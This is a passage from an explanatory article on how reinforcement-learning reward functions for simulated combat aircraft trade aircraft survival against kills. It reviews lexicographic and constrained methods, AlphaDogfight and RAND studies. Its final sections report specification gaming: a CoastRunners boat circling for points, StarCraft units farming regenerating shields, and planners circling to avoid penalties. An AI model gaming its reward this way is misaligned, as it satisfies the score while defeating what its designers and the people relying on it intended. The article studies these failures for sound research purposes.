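*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses a similar filter for planning with known probabilities. Its first objective can be the worst single cost along a route instead of the total, which might suit a designer whose main concern is the most dangerous moment of a flight.

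The second family changes the parameters of a neural network directly. In outline, it improves recovery until it can do no better and records the level reached, k₁. It then improves kills while keeping recovery at or above k₁ − τ, by maximising

J₂ + λ(J₁ − k₁ + τ).

The number λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that training adjusts. It rises when recovery drops below the minimum permitted level and falls, though never below zero, when recovery is above it. In practice the algorithm runs both stages at once but updates faster for recovery, so recovery has effectively settled before the slower updates for kills make much difference.

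This version has the same guarantees as the ordinary algorithm it builds on, provided that the rewards are bounded and the policy varies smoothly with its parameters. If the ordinary algorithm finds the best policy for one reward, the ranked version finds the lexicographically best one, up to an error that depends on what the networks can represent. For LPPO, which builds on the PPO algorithm, the proof covers two-layer networks, and the error disappears only as they become infinitely wide. Another variant is guaranteed to find only a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. If a controller learned a mediocre way of getting home, it would then give that standard full priority over kills.

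### What happened in the experiments

Skalse and colleagues tested their algorithms against constraint-based methods in three simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In one task the agent crossed a large grid with unsafe squares, and on a tenth of its moves the simulator pushed it in a random direction. The value-based learner was the safest but earned no reward, much like the parked aircraft. The two policy-gradient learners were about as safe as two of the constraint-based methods and earned the most reward.

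Another task was to drive a car through a busy intersection. The car earned 10 points for reaching its destination and a penalty of 1 for each collision, and avoiding collisions ranked above reaching the destination. Every algorithm collided about as often as a car driving at random, but learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the agent makes progress on the second objective when the first is too difficult. For a combat aircraft it would be a bad way to fail, because a controller that could not learn to survive would learn to attack instead.

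Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, extended the value-based approach to continuous actions, such as any angle of bank. Their method first learns the higher-priority task alone. In each state, it then marks the actions whose value is within a threshold of the best, which they call the action indifference space. Let c(s, a) be 1 for those actions and 0 for all others. The combined value is

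Q(s, a) = ln c(s, a) + Q₂(s, a).

Since ln 1 is 0 and ln 0 is minus infinity, a permitted action keeps its value for the second task and a forbidden one can never be chosen. The first stage of training encourages varied behaviour to find as many nearly optimal actions as possible and leave more options for the second task.

This expresses the priority as a single number without contradicting the axiomatic result, because minus infinity is not an ordinary reward and c depends on what the network has learned about safety in one particular environment. A designer could not set c beforehand as a fixed number of points for a landing.

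Rietz and colleagues prove that the method converges when the number of actions is finite, and rely on approximation when it is not. In their first experiment, an agent had to reach the top of a map without touching an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. They trained obstacle avoidance and navigation separately, then combined them without further training. The agent never hit the obstacle but sometimes got stuck inside the U, because the navigation values still directed it straight through the wall. After retraining on recorded data, it left the U and went around, and did about as well as a conventional path planner. An aircraft trained separately to attack and to return home could similarly get stuck circling outside a defended area until it ran low on fuel.

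Of the six methods the researchers compared, only their own kept collisions at zero while learning to reach the goal. Some of the others allowed collisions in order to reach it faster. The priority also held in a simulation of a robot arm with nine controls. The researchers had to choose the thresholds by hand, and, as in the earlier algorithm, the losses a threshold allows in each state can add up over a long flight.

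Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, tried to avoid thresholds. Their algorithm calculates the change to the network that would improve each objective, then removes any part of a lower-priority change that would worsen a higher-priority objective. They tested it on a map where the agent had to stay inside the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. After a million training steps, averaged over ten runs, LPPO was still going through the obstacle in all three versions of the task, while the new method kept the obstacle penalty at about zero. In the version with one goal, this safety came with a lower score for reaching the goal, 427 against 740 for LPPO.

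Qiu and colleagues blame LPPO's failure on its sensitivity to the multiplier's settings. Without a scheduler that spread training evenly across the priority levels, their own method also failed to avoid the obstacle in the one-goal version.

Qiu and colleagues' top priority was staying inside the boundary, where LPPO scored a perfect 100 and the new method scored 98. A strict ordering would therefore prefer LPPO, even though it went through the obstacle. They attribute the missing two points to leftover random exploration and treat the task as complete. That seems sensible, but it means they allowed some slack when they applied a strict ordering.

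### Limiting losses with a learned price

In a constrained Markov decision process, the aircraft maximises expected kills subject to a limit on losses, such as a minimum recovery chance of 0.90. Training usually handles the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, much as LPPO does. The policy maximises

J₂ + λ(J₁ − 0.90),

and after each round the algorithm updates the multiplier by the rule

λ ← max{0, λ + η(0.90 − J₁)},

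where η sets the size of the adjustment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. The price rises when the policy is over its limit and can fall when the policy is safer than it needs to be.

In the three-option example, λ is measured in kills. Leaving out the constant, going home scores 0.99λ, attacking one target scores 1 + 0.95λ, and attacking two scores 2 + 0.85λ. The aircraft attacks two targets if λ is below 10, attacks one if it is between 10 and 25, and goes home if it is above 25. These are the thresholds of 1,000 and 2,500 points from the weighted sum, divided by the 100 points for a kill. Training finds this weight, which the designer would otherwise have to choose.

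Training may not settle on one policy, however. If λ starts at zero, the aircraft attacks both targets. Its recovery chance is then 0.85, below the required 0.90, so λ rises. Once λ passes 10, the aircraft attacks only one target. Its recovery chance is then 0.95, above the requirement, so λ falls until the aircraft attacks both again. The final policy therefore depends on when engineers stop training, and it might lose either 5 or 15 aircraft per hundred flights.

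The method is known to oscillate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns that a multiplier that reacts too slowly allows violations. One remedy, borrowed from autopilot controllers, adjusts the multiplier according to both the size of the error and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating outside disturbances and compensating for them, which reduced oscillation in simulation. Damping can steady the multiplier at 10, but at that value attacking one target and attacking two score the same, and only a random mixture of the two meets the limit exactly.

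In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine a cost limit with an ordering of objectives and train only on recorded data, so nothing can crash during training. A safety phase reduces the expected cost, then a performance phase raises the reward while a multiplier penalizes increases in cost. The performance phase accepts any policy within the cost limit, so the method works like setting a minimum chance of recovery, although they present it as a strict hierarchy. They report fewer violations than other constrained methods on simulated robot and driving tasks.

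Yang and colleagues also prove that the expected cost exceeds the limit by at most an error that shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. The proof applies to the policy produced by the safety phase, before it is trained for reward. For an aircraft, that would be the controller before it learned to attack. They assume that safety carries over to the final policy and rely on the multiplier to preserve it. The proof also assumes that the recordings cover whatever the policy might do, which is doubtful in combat. The data requirement grows with the fourth power of the planning horizon, so planning ten times as far ahead would take 10,000 times as much data.

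Discounting can also weaken constraints, because the limit often applies to the discounted cost, as in *LexiSafe*. With a discount factor of 0.99, the certain loss of an aircraft 300 steps from now counts as about 0.05, so a limit of 0.10 would allow it.

### An average limit is not a promise about each flight

If the aircraft must do the same thing on every flight, the 0.90 minimum limits it to attacking one target. If it may choose at random, it can average more kills. Let x be the probability of attacking two targets and 1 − x the probability of attacking one. The recovery chance is 0.95 − 0.10x, which meets the minimum as long as x is at most 0.5. The best policy therefore attacks one target or two with equal probability. It averages 1.5 kills, and its overall recovery chance is exactly 0.90. However, the recovery chance is only 0.85 on flights that attack two targets, so a commander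 who expected at least 0.90 on every flight would be wrong half the time.

Slack has the same loophole when it applies to the whole policy. With a slack of 0.05, the aircraft could attack two targets on a tenth of its flights and still average 0.94.

The coin also shows that the constraint breaks the independence axiom. On its own, attacking two targets is forbidden and attacking one is allowed. Now suppose that the aircraft will attack one target if the coin lands heads, and has to decide what to do on tails. Attacking two on tails is now allowed and produces more kills, so it becomes the better choice. What the aircraft should do on tails depends on what it would have done on heads. Shakerinava and colleagues trace two awkward features of constrained problems to such violations: the best policy may have to act at random, and it may depend on how likely each starting situation is. Under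 a strict ordering, they prove, a single non-random policy is best from every starting situation. (Their proof assumes that both objectives are discounted, but for flights of limited length a designer can get the same result by planning backwards from the last step.)

Banning random choices does not solve the problem, because the average also runs over missions. If half the missions are easy and have a recovery chance of 0.99, the chance on the hard half can fall to 0.81 and the overall figure is still 0.90. The easy missions let the policy take more risk on the hard ones, where the crew planning the mission probably cares most about recovery.

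A designer can instead apply the limit to each situation separately. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to produce a different multiplier for each state. Using a network makes the oscillation worse, because it can penalise safe states that resemble nearby dangerous ones, and because later training can erase penalties that are still needed. The paper's method steadies the training by adding a more immediate response to violations. Even a limit that held on every flight would only cap the probability of losing the aircraft. An aircraft with a 0.90 chance of recovery on each flight has a 65% chance of being lost within ten flights.

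*Chance constraints* limit the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold, instead of limiting the average total cost. Skalse and colleagues tested one such method on a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The method had to keep the cost below 10 with probability at least 0.95, and it had difficulty learning a safe policy. For the loss of a single aircraft, a chance constraint adds nothing, because the number of losses is either 0 or 1 and its average is already the probability of a loss.

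For a group of aircraft, it matters whether a constraint limits the average number of losses or the probability of losing several aircraft on one mission. In a group of four, one policy might lose a single aircraft on 40% of missions, while another loses all four on 10% of missions. Both lose an average of 0.4 aircraft per mission, so a limit on the average treats them the same. A rule that allows more than one loss on at most 5% of missions permits the first policy but not the second.

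Any of these limits may be impossible to meet. In the three-option example, a minimum recovery chance of 0.995 is impossible, so the multiplier keeps rising, and once it passes 25 the aircraft goes home. The limit then acts like a strict ordering, but the ever-growing weight also causes numerical problems. It is worse when two limits conflict. If the designer demands a recovery chance of at least 0.97 and an average of at least one kill, no mixture of the options satisfies both. The two multipliers push in opposite directions, and which demand gives way can depend on units and learning rates that nobody chose to express a priority. Qiu and colleagues make the same objection to unranked constraints.

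A limit can also become impossible to meet during a flight. If damage has cut the aircraft's best chance of getting home to 0.60, every option breaks a minimum of 0.90, and the constraint does not rank 0.60 above 0.10. A slack of 0.05 is measured from the best chance available, so it still requires at least 0.55. Skalse and colleagues give a similar reason for using an ordering when the designer does not know how much safety is attainable. A sensible rule for an aircraft would probably combine the two by pursuing kills only among options that meet the minimum and, if none does, taking the option with the highest chance of recovery.

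## Simulated air combat: the reward functions researchers publish

Studies of simulated air combat usually report the points for a kill and the penalty for losing the aircraft. A reader can use these to work out how much risk the aircraft should accept, and can sometimes compare the result with what the aircraft did.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16s in one-on-one gun fights. DeMay, White and colleagues, whose laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran the event, describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022). In the deciding match, an agent from Heron Systems, a small company, shot down Lockheed Martin's agent 16 times and lost four times. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) credits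 the victory to "aggressive and precise maneuvers".

Each loss counted against Heron as one engagement in the tally, and the next engagement started afresh. One loss for every four kills was enough to win the final comfortably. A real aircraft with a one-in-five chance of being lost in each fight would last five fights on average.

The Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations* describes a tactic that brought the agent within 100 feet of a midair collision. In training, US pilots normally have to stay 500 feet apart and may not face off directly, partly because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. The article attributes the agent's behaviour to its lack of self-preservation instincts, but the scoring alone may explain it. If the reward function subtracts no more for a loss than it adds for a win, a dangerous attack is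 worth making whenever it wins more fights than it loses. DeMay and colleagues do not give Heron's reward function, so it is unclear whether training penalised near-collisions. The human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and was in no danger either, but still used tactics much like those of real F-16 pilots.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, which switched between specialised policies, including one that Pierron and Lahire call "conservative". The agent came second, but a match between two such different agents cannot show whether caution was the reason.

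### Six recent designs

Air combat has since become a popular subject for reinforcement learning. Pierron and Lahire counted three papers with both terms in their titles in 2017 and 48 in 2023. Their main table compares 22 studies by algorithm, simulator, use of radar and other features, but not by reward function, so comparing priorities requires reading the individual papers. Six from 2025 and 2026 show how much the reward functions differ.

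*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) uses one policy to fight, another to escape, and a "commander" policy to choose between them for each aircraft. The fighting policy trained in two-against-two fights with increasingly capable opponents, and the commander then trained in three-against-three fights. The simulator keeps every aircraft at the same altitude. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to three dimensions with a realistic flight model.

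*Light Aircraft Game* (Cao, 2025) compares two learning algorithms in a free simulator of that name, with and without missiles. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2026) trains pairs of aircraft to fight with long-range missiles. Every 20 episodes, its method tests five altered copies of the policy and moves the original towards the best one if that copy does clearly better. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (Kar, Dey and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple two-dimensional game in which a jet must hit a target and can either fight or avoid an enemy jet. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents an open simulator for long-range combat and tests policies in it against a rule-based opponent.

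Four of the six give fixed points for individual kills and losses. The last column of the table applies the earlier rule that a kill is worth taking when its points exceed the added chance of a loss times the penalty for a loss. The column leaves out discounting and the small rewards that most designs give at every step.

| Reward function | Points for a kill | Penalty for losing the aircraft | Added risk of loss worth taking for one kill |
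|---|---|---|---|
| Selmonaj and colleagues, two dimensions, fighting policy | 1 to 2 | 2 if shot down | Up to 50–100% |
| Same study, commander | 1 | 1 if shot down | Up to 100% |
| Selmonaj and colleagues, three dimensions, attack policy | 1 to 10 | 5 | Up to 20–100% |
| Same study, commander | 1 to 5 | 5 | Up to 20–100% |
| Cao | 200 | 200 | Up to 100% |
| Kar and colleagues, enemy jet | 100 | 1,500 | Up to 7% |
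| Same study, mission target | 200 | 1,500, against 1,000 for surviving without a hit | Up to 71% |

In five of the seven rows, a kill can be worth an almost certain loss. Only the enemy-jet row would be roughly acceptable to the commander imagined earlier, who would accept 5 percentage points of extra risk for a kill.

Cao's reward function is the simplest case. An aircraft that shoots down one opponent and is then shot down scores zero, the same as one that survives without a kill. A crash also subtracts 200 points.

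Kar and colleagues subtract 1,000 points for mission failure and another 500 for an event they leave undefined, which appears to be a hit by the enemy. If both apply when the enemy shoots it down, the jet loses 1,500 points, far more than the 300 available for hitting the target and the enemy. Most of this penalty discourages mission failure rather than the loss of the jet, because a jet that survives until time runs out has presumably also failed its mission and loses 1,000 points anyway. An attack on the target with a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of getting the jet shot down is therefore better than running out of time. Discounting weakens this incentive to attack when the time limit is far off, because the penalty for running out of time then counts for little.

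Li and colleagues give a team 1,000 points for victory and deduct 1,000 for defeat, both multiplied by a weight of 0.3, with no separate points for kills or losses. A team therefore receives the same 300 points for winning whether one or both of its aircraft survive. Survival still has some indirect value, because the side with more aircraft left wins if time runs out. An aircraft also receives small rewards at each step for pointing at a nearby enemy, and penalties when a missile is close.

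Sun and Tan let the user set the priority by weighting separate reward terms for survival, missile evasion, winning and other things. Their simulator can also report how much each term contributed to the score. Cao's results show why this breakdown is useful. The best average score in the missile task was about 1,090, but shooting down two opponents earns only 400. Unless the total counts each kill more than once, most of it must have come from other rewards, presumably those for facing the enemy and staying within range. An aircraft that earned enough of these rewards could score well even if it was often shot down.

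### How far the points put survival first

Selmonaj and colleagues are the most explicit about priority. In the two-dimensional study, they wanted an aircraft that shot down two opponents and then left the map to finish with a negative score. It does, because leaving loses it 5 points and two kills earn at most 4. But an aircraft that is shot down after two kills scores between 0 and 2, which is at least as good as surviving without a kill. The commander's reward deducts only 2 points for leaving the map and gives 1 for each kill, so an aircraft that shoots down two opponents and then leaves scores zero.

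They made the penalty large because they expected aircraft to leave the map less often than they were shot down, and wanted these rarer events to influence training. That is a sensible way to train a policy, but it means a penalty's size does not always show how bad the designers thought the outcome was.

Discounting weakens the priority further. The two-dimensional study uses a discount factor of 0.95 and time steps of typically a tenth of a second. Two kills earn at least 2 points, and if the aircraft will leave the map 18 steps (about two seconds) later, the 5-point penalty is discounted to less than that. These aircraft turn at no more than 5 degrees a second, so one heading straight for the edge has to start turning much more than two seconds before reaching it.

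In the three-dimensional study, the attack policy gets 10 points for a kill from directly behind and loses 5 if the aircraft crashes or is shot down, so it would gain by trading the aircraft for one such kill. The designers also trained a defensive policy, which has the same penalty but gets no points for kills. The commander chooses between the two policies, so its reward matters more to how the whole system ranks recovery against kills. The commander's largest reward for a kill equals its penalty for a loss, so it gains nothing by trading one aircraft for one kill, but it does gain by trading one aircraft for two.

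If survival stands in for recovery, none of the five designs with fixed points enforces even an outcome ordering, the weakest of the three meanings of "recovery comes first". The two-dimensional fighting policy comes closest, but only for leaving the map. Kar and colleagues rank every successful flight above every loss, but rank survival without hitting the target far below success. A user of Sun and Tan's simulator could produce an outcome ordering by giving survival a large enough weight. None of the six designs uses a strict ordering of survival chances or sets a minimum chance of survival.

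### What the win rates leave out

The best commander in the two-dimensional study won 63.7% of its fights, lost 16.2% and drew 20.1%. These are results for teams of three. A team wins by destroying all three opponents, even if it loses two of its own aircraft, and draws if each side has at least one survivor. The friendly side could therefore have lost anywhere from 16% to 72% of its aircraft. At 16%, an aircraft would last about six fights on average, while at 72% it would usually be lost in the first.

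The other studies have similar gaps. Li and colleagues report a win rate of about 90% late in training, but not in how many of those wins the winner lost an aircraft. Kar and colleagues report that their jet succeeded in 825 of 1,000 test flights, but not how many of the 175 failures were shootdowns and how many were time-outs. Cao reports average scores without any win, loss or crash rates.

Sun and Tan report only win rates, from 960 test flights for each combination of policy and aircraft. A policy trained on the F-16 won 53% of its fights in that aircraft, 22% in an F/A-18 and 80% in an F-22. When the researchers gave the F-22 the F-16's flight-control settings, the same policy won none. The policy and its reward function were the same in all these tests, so a win rate may depend more on the aircraft and its controls than on the priorities in the reward.

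A similar problem arises in the two-dimensional study, where researchers trained eight versions of the commander, all with the full reward function. They varied what the commander could observe, which orders it could give and whether it controlled aircraft individually or as a team. The share of fights in which the whole team was lost ranged from 16% to 29%. A reader who compared two of these results without knowing about these changes might easily and wrongly credit the difference to the reward.

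Ordering escape more often did not reliably save the team either. The best commander ordered escape 13% of the time. A version that could order an attack but not choose the target ordered escape 29% of the time, yet lost its whole team slightly more often, in 18% of fights. It also had more draws and fewer wins.

### When researchers changed the penalties

Kar and colleagues found their reward function by trial and error, and Li and colleagues chose their weights "empirically" and then kept them fixed. Both teams presumably saw how other values affected their aircraft, but they published results only for their final values. Cao uses one set of points throughout. Sun and Tan's simulator lets users change the survival weight in a configuration file, but none of their experiments changes it.

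Selmonaj and colleagues did compare different rewards in the two-dimensional study, although they never varied the ratio of kill points to the penalty for enemy fire. One experiment concerned the escape policy. The basic version received only penalties, for being shot down, hitting a friendly aircraft or leaving the map. A second version also gained 0.1 points for each step spent more than 13 km from opponents and lost 0.1 for each step within 6 km. A third made the bonus depend on flying faster than 600 knots as well. (On the published figures, the slower of the two aircraft types has a top speed of 600 knots, so it could never earn this bonus.)

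Aircraft trained with the penalties alone did best and survived longest. Those trained with the bonuses suffered more defeats, especially when the bonus depended on speed, and the faster aircraft also left the map more often. Selmonaj and colleagues explain that an aircraft could collect enough bonuses to finish with a positive score even if it was destroyed. The bonuses for twenty steps at a safe distance do equal the penalty for being shot down. But this explanation seems incomplete, because a destroyed aircraft also stops earning bonuses, which is a further incentive to survive. The speed requirement is a more convincing cause of the worst result, since it rewarded flying that took aircraft off the map.

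In another experiment, Selmonaj and colleagues increased the penalty for friendly fire. The basic fighting reward takes 2 points from an aircraft that destroys a friendly one. The new version also took 2 points from the victim, to make both aircraft more careful. Friendly fire became less common, but so did kills, and more fights ended in draws. The researchers kept the original reward because accepting some risk of friendly fire gave better combat results. A designer who put recovery first might have chosen the new version based on the same data.

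The fighting policy also kept taking a risk that its reward did not favor. In tests of the training method, most of the remaining losses happened when two aircraft flew straight at each other and both fired, with equal chances of destroying the other. With up to 2 points for a kill and a 2-point penalty for a loss, such an exchange averages zero points at best. The aircraft may have entered it by mistake or had no better option by then. Either way, one could not have predicted from the points alone how often it happened.

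### Surviving the fight without getting home

None of the six designs scores flying home or landing. Some score survival, but only until the episode ends. In Kar and colleagues' game, the episode ends when the jet hits the target. In most of the others, it ends when one side has no aircraft left or time runs out. An aircraft that finishes the fight without enough fuel to reach a runway counts as a survivor, as does one deep in enemy territory with no weapons left.

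Map boundaries can also interfere with recovery. Li and colleagues treat an aircraft that reaches the boundary as destroyed. In the two-dimensional study, the fighting policy's penalty for leaving the map is two and a half times its penalty for being shot down. Boundaries are a reasonable way to keep the aircraft in a simulated fight from drifting apart, but an aircraft whose base lies outside the map has to cross one to get home. The two-dimensional study's reward would teach it that going home is worse than being shot down. Kar and colleagues cancel any move that would take the jet out of the area, so the jet could never reach a base outside that area.

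Researchers studying combat tactics have little need to simulate the flight home, and leaving it out makes training faster. But without it, even a perfect survival rate in one of these simulators would be weak evidence about recovery. To measure recovery, a simulator would need to include at least a base, a fuel limit and the threats along the way back, and to continue each episode until the aircraft landed or was lost.

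### What a controlled comparison would take

To find out how the balance of points affects behaviour, researchers would have to train several policies that differ only in the penalty for a loss, test them against the same opponents, and report kills and lost aircraft separately. In theory, the policy should change abruptly at certain penalties, as it does in the three-option example. A neural network trained in a complicated fight might change more gradually, or hardly at all over a wide range of penalties, and none of the six studies can show which of these happens.

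Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015) compared three reward functions in *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, using the same simulated fights between two learning aircraft and one scripted opponent. The first function rewarded only winning, the second also rewarded winning quickly and saving missiles, and the third rewarded each missile according to its calculated chance of destroying the target. For each function and each of four opponent tactics, they repeated the learning process 150 times with 100 fights per repetition, for a total of 180,000 fights. The third function performed significantly better than the others.

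Their experiment could not measure willingness to risk the aircraft, because whichever side scored the first hit won. They made the missiles harmless when testing the reward based on hit chances. Their simple learning method selects from a set of written rules, which takes much less computation to repeat than training a neural network. One team in Pierron and Lahire's survey needed 18 to 21 days to train each type of agent.

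Newer simulators make the computing time more manageable. Sun and Tan's simulator processes about 144 steps a second in a two-against-two fight, and their longest training runs took about 22.5 million steps. At that speed, one run needs about 44 hours of simulation on a single process, not counting the time spent updating the network. Testing five penalties with five runs each would take about 45 days, or less if the runs went in parallel. Repeated runs matter because two policies trained with the same reward can turn out differently. Sun and Tan trained each of their two multi-aircraft examples only once, and say the results therefore do not support a ranking of the algorithms.

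Testing the finished policies would take fewer resources. In 960 flights, a policy with a 0.99 chance of survival per flight would lose about 10 aircraft, while one with a 0.95 chance would lose about 48, a difference large enough to see clearly. But code is public for only six of the 22 studies in Pierron and Lahire's table, so outsiders would have to rebuild most of the others before they could change a penalty.

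## Simulation experiments in which the reward was met and the intention missed

Few published air combat studies describe what their aircraft did under reward functions that failed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) do warn of such failures in *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, an older study of strikes on air defences. They describe a prototype mission planner built at RAND, a US nonprofit research institute. The planner learned by trial and error to attack a surface-to-air missile site in a standard US Defense Department combat simulator.

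RAND had little choice but to simulate. Real missions that faced air defences provide far less data than machine learning normally needs, and nearly all of them succeeded. A planner trained on those records would have hardly any examples of missions it should have refused.

### Avoiding penalties by avoiding the fight

RAND's missions were highly simplified versions of attacks on air defences. In such a task, a planner can raise its score by recognising hard cases and declining to attack, which is a useful skill but a different one from attacking well.

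A hypothetical set of 100 missions shows how much a planner can raise its score by refusing missions, a milder version of the aircraft that never takes off. Suppose attacks succeed 80% of the time on 50 easy missions and 20% of the time on 50 hard ones, and every failure loses the aircraft. A success earns 1 point, a loss subtracts 1 and staying away scores zero. A planner that always attacks destroys 50 sites, loses 50 aircraft and scores zero. One that refuses the hard missions destroys 40 sites, loses 10 aircraft and scores 30, although its attacks are no better. That result would satisfy a commander who puts recovery first, but not one who needed the other ten sites destroyed.

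Penalties can also produce a less useful kind of caution. Suppose a designer penalises an aircraft for being shot down, and it learns to keep away from the missile site. If the designer then penalises fleeing, the aircraft might learn to fly in circles, which would avoid both penalties but neither destroy the site nor bring anyone home.

A designer could discourage circling with a third penalty of, say, 1 point per step. But if the flight lasts 200 steps and losing the aircraft deducts 100 points, the aircraft now scores higher by flying straight into a missile than by circling to the end. Each of these penalties rules out one way of not attacking without making a successful attack easier to learn.

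### Failures of the reward and failures of the algorithm

The circling can come from a flaw in the reward or from a learning algorithm that has not found a better behaviour, and the two faults need different repairs. The figures below are hypothetical and assume that destroying the site earns 100 points and that every failed attack loses the aircraft.

| Behaviour | Average score, 100-point penalty for a loss | Average score, 3,000-point penalty |
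|---|---|---|
| Attack by an untrained policy, 5% success | −90 | −2,845 |
| Stay away or circle | 0 | 0 |
| Attack by a skilled policy, 96% success | +92 | −24 |

With the 100-point penalty, a skilled attack is the best option, so an aircraft that circles has failed to learn. At first, almost every attack ends in a loss, and staying away immediately improves the score by 90 points. To do better still, the aircraft would have to keep practising attacks, which lose points on average until more than half of them succeed. With the 3,000-point penalty, staying away is the best option even for a skilled policy. An aircraft that circles has then learned correctly, and if the designer finds it too cautious, the cause is the point values they chose.

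To find out which fault is present, the designer can have a scripted or human pilot fly the intended mission many times in the simulator and calculate the average score under the reward function. If the intended behaviour scores lower than circling, the reward needs changing. If it scores higher, the aircraft needs a better algorithm or easier practice missions. Potential-based shaping could help only in the second case, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

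The RAND study found faults in the algorithm as well as in the reward. Pure reinforcement learning algorithms, it reported, can be inefficient and prone to collapse, in which a policy's performance breaks down during training. One cause is that a trial-and-error learner produces its own training data. If a bad update makes the aircraft turn away from every missile site, it no longer comes under attack and so collects no data from which to learn that turning away was a mistake.

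Zhang and colleagues regard proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as a step towards solving this problem, because it limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO makes an action more likely if it turns out better than expected, but raising its probability by more than a set margin, often 20%, in one update does not further improve the training objective.

They also expect trained algorithms to cope fairly easily with changes in the number and location of aircraft and defences. Designers would need to test this for each policy. Changing the aircraft's starting position does not alter the points for any outcome, but it can put the policy in situations that did not occur in training.

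A better algorithm would not cure circling if the points really did favour it. The aircraft might just learn to circle sooner.

### Adjusting the risk and pricing decoys

An ordinary reward function fixes the planner's risk tolerance before training, so a commander cannot later set the planner to accept more danger for an important target and less for a minor one. Changing the tolerance requires choosing new reward values and retraining.

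In principle, a designer could make the ratio of kill points to recovery points an input to the network, vary it from flight to flight in training and adjust the reward to match. The commander would then set the ratio before take-off.

Training would have to include many flights in which the setting changes the best decision. In the earlier three-option example, every recovery reward between 1,000 and 2,500 points leads to the same single attack, so a policy trained only within that range could ignore the setting without losing any reward. It might then ignore the setting in service too.

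Zhang and colleagues found that strike aircraft could learn to work with jammers and decoys against a missile site. If a reward function subtracts nothing for the loss of a decoy, sacrificing one raises the expected reward whenever it improves the fighter's chances even slightly. That may be about right for a decoy that its owners don't expect to get back. It would be badly wrong for a $30 million drone flying in the decoy's place, and a success rate that counted only the missile site and the fighter would not show the problem.

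### Who can write a suitable reward

Zhang and colleagues warn that reward functions can change behaviour drastically and often unexpectedly, and that designers must take care to capture risk and intent. In a later RAND study, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (2024), Scholl, Briggs and colleagues tested learned planners on routes into defended airspace. They advise the Air Force to train AI specialists who also understand military mission planning in depth, because people who don't know the field may not recognise undesirable behaviour and so may be unable to write a reward that discourages it.

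Anyone can see that flying in circles is wrong. It takes more knowledge to judge whether refusing an attack was prudent or timid, or whether an aircraft has kept enough fuel to reach a second runway if the first is closed. A programmer who doesn't know that pilots plan for a second runway won't reward keeping that fuel in reserve, or notice when it is missing.

In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, a RAND report, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) found that the Defense Department probably lacks enough specialists in reinforcement learning and has difficulty keeping those it trains. They add that training becomes harder to define precisely as an application gets broader, and recommend starting with narrow ones. Adding the flight home to a combat task broadens it, so this advice conflicts with the need to train for recovery.

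Scholl and colleagues also found that learned planners typically did worse than conventional optimisation but could respond faster when a new threat appeared. They recommend that operators review and judge the plans. This catches some bad rewards before they do harm, if the operators have time. However, a learned planner is most useful when a new route is needed in seconds rather than minutes, which is when operators are least likely to review it carefully.

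Expertise helps a designer recognise a bad result, but it does not guarantee a good reward function at the first attempt. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour, reports that most experienced developers now expect a reward function to have loopholes. It recommends testing the function repeatedly and continuing to distrust it even afterwards.

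### Exploiting the reward as written

Reward hacking is also called *specification gaming*. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in the reward from flaws in the simulated environment, but accept that the boundary is fuzzy.

The best-known flawed reward comes from a 2016 experiment with CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race, and used the game's score as the reward, which also gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there, timing each lap to hit them as they returned. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. Dharna and colleagues point out that examining the reward alone would not have revealed the problem. On a course without the lagoon, or with the targets in other places, the same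 reward might have led the agent to race normally.

In a case closer to air combat, researchers trained teams of units to fight together in the war game StarCraft II. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, gave Dharna and colleagues a new account of it for their 2026 collection. The units earned reward for damaging an enemy's health or shield, and one type of enemy could regenerate its shield. The units learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for the shield to recover and remove it again. If an enemy had 100 points of health and 50 of shield, destroying it would earn 150 points, while removing the shield ten times would earn 500.

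An aircraft rewarded for damaging its target could fail at both objectives, letting the target survive and staying within range of the enemy longer than it needed to. Many published air combat reward functions also reward intermediate results, such as pointing at an opponent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the peacetime example of a drone that collects its reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low.

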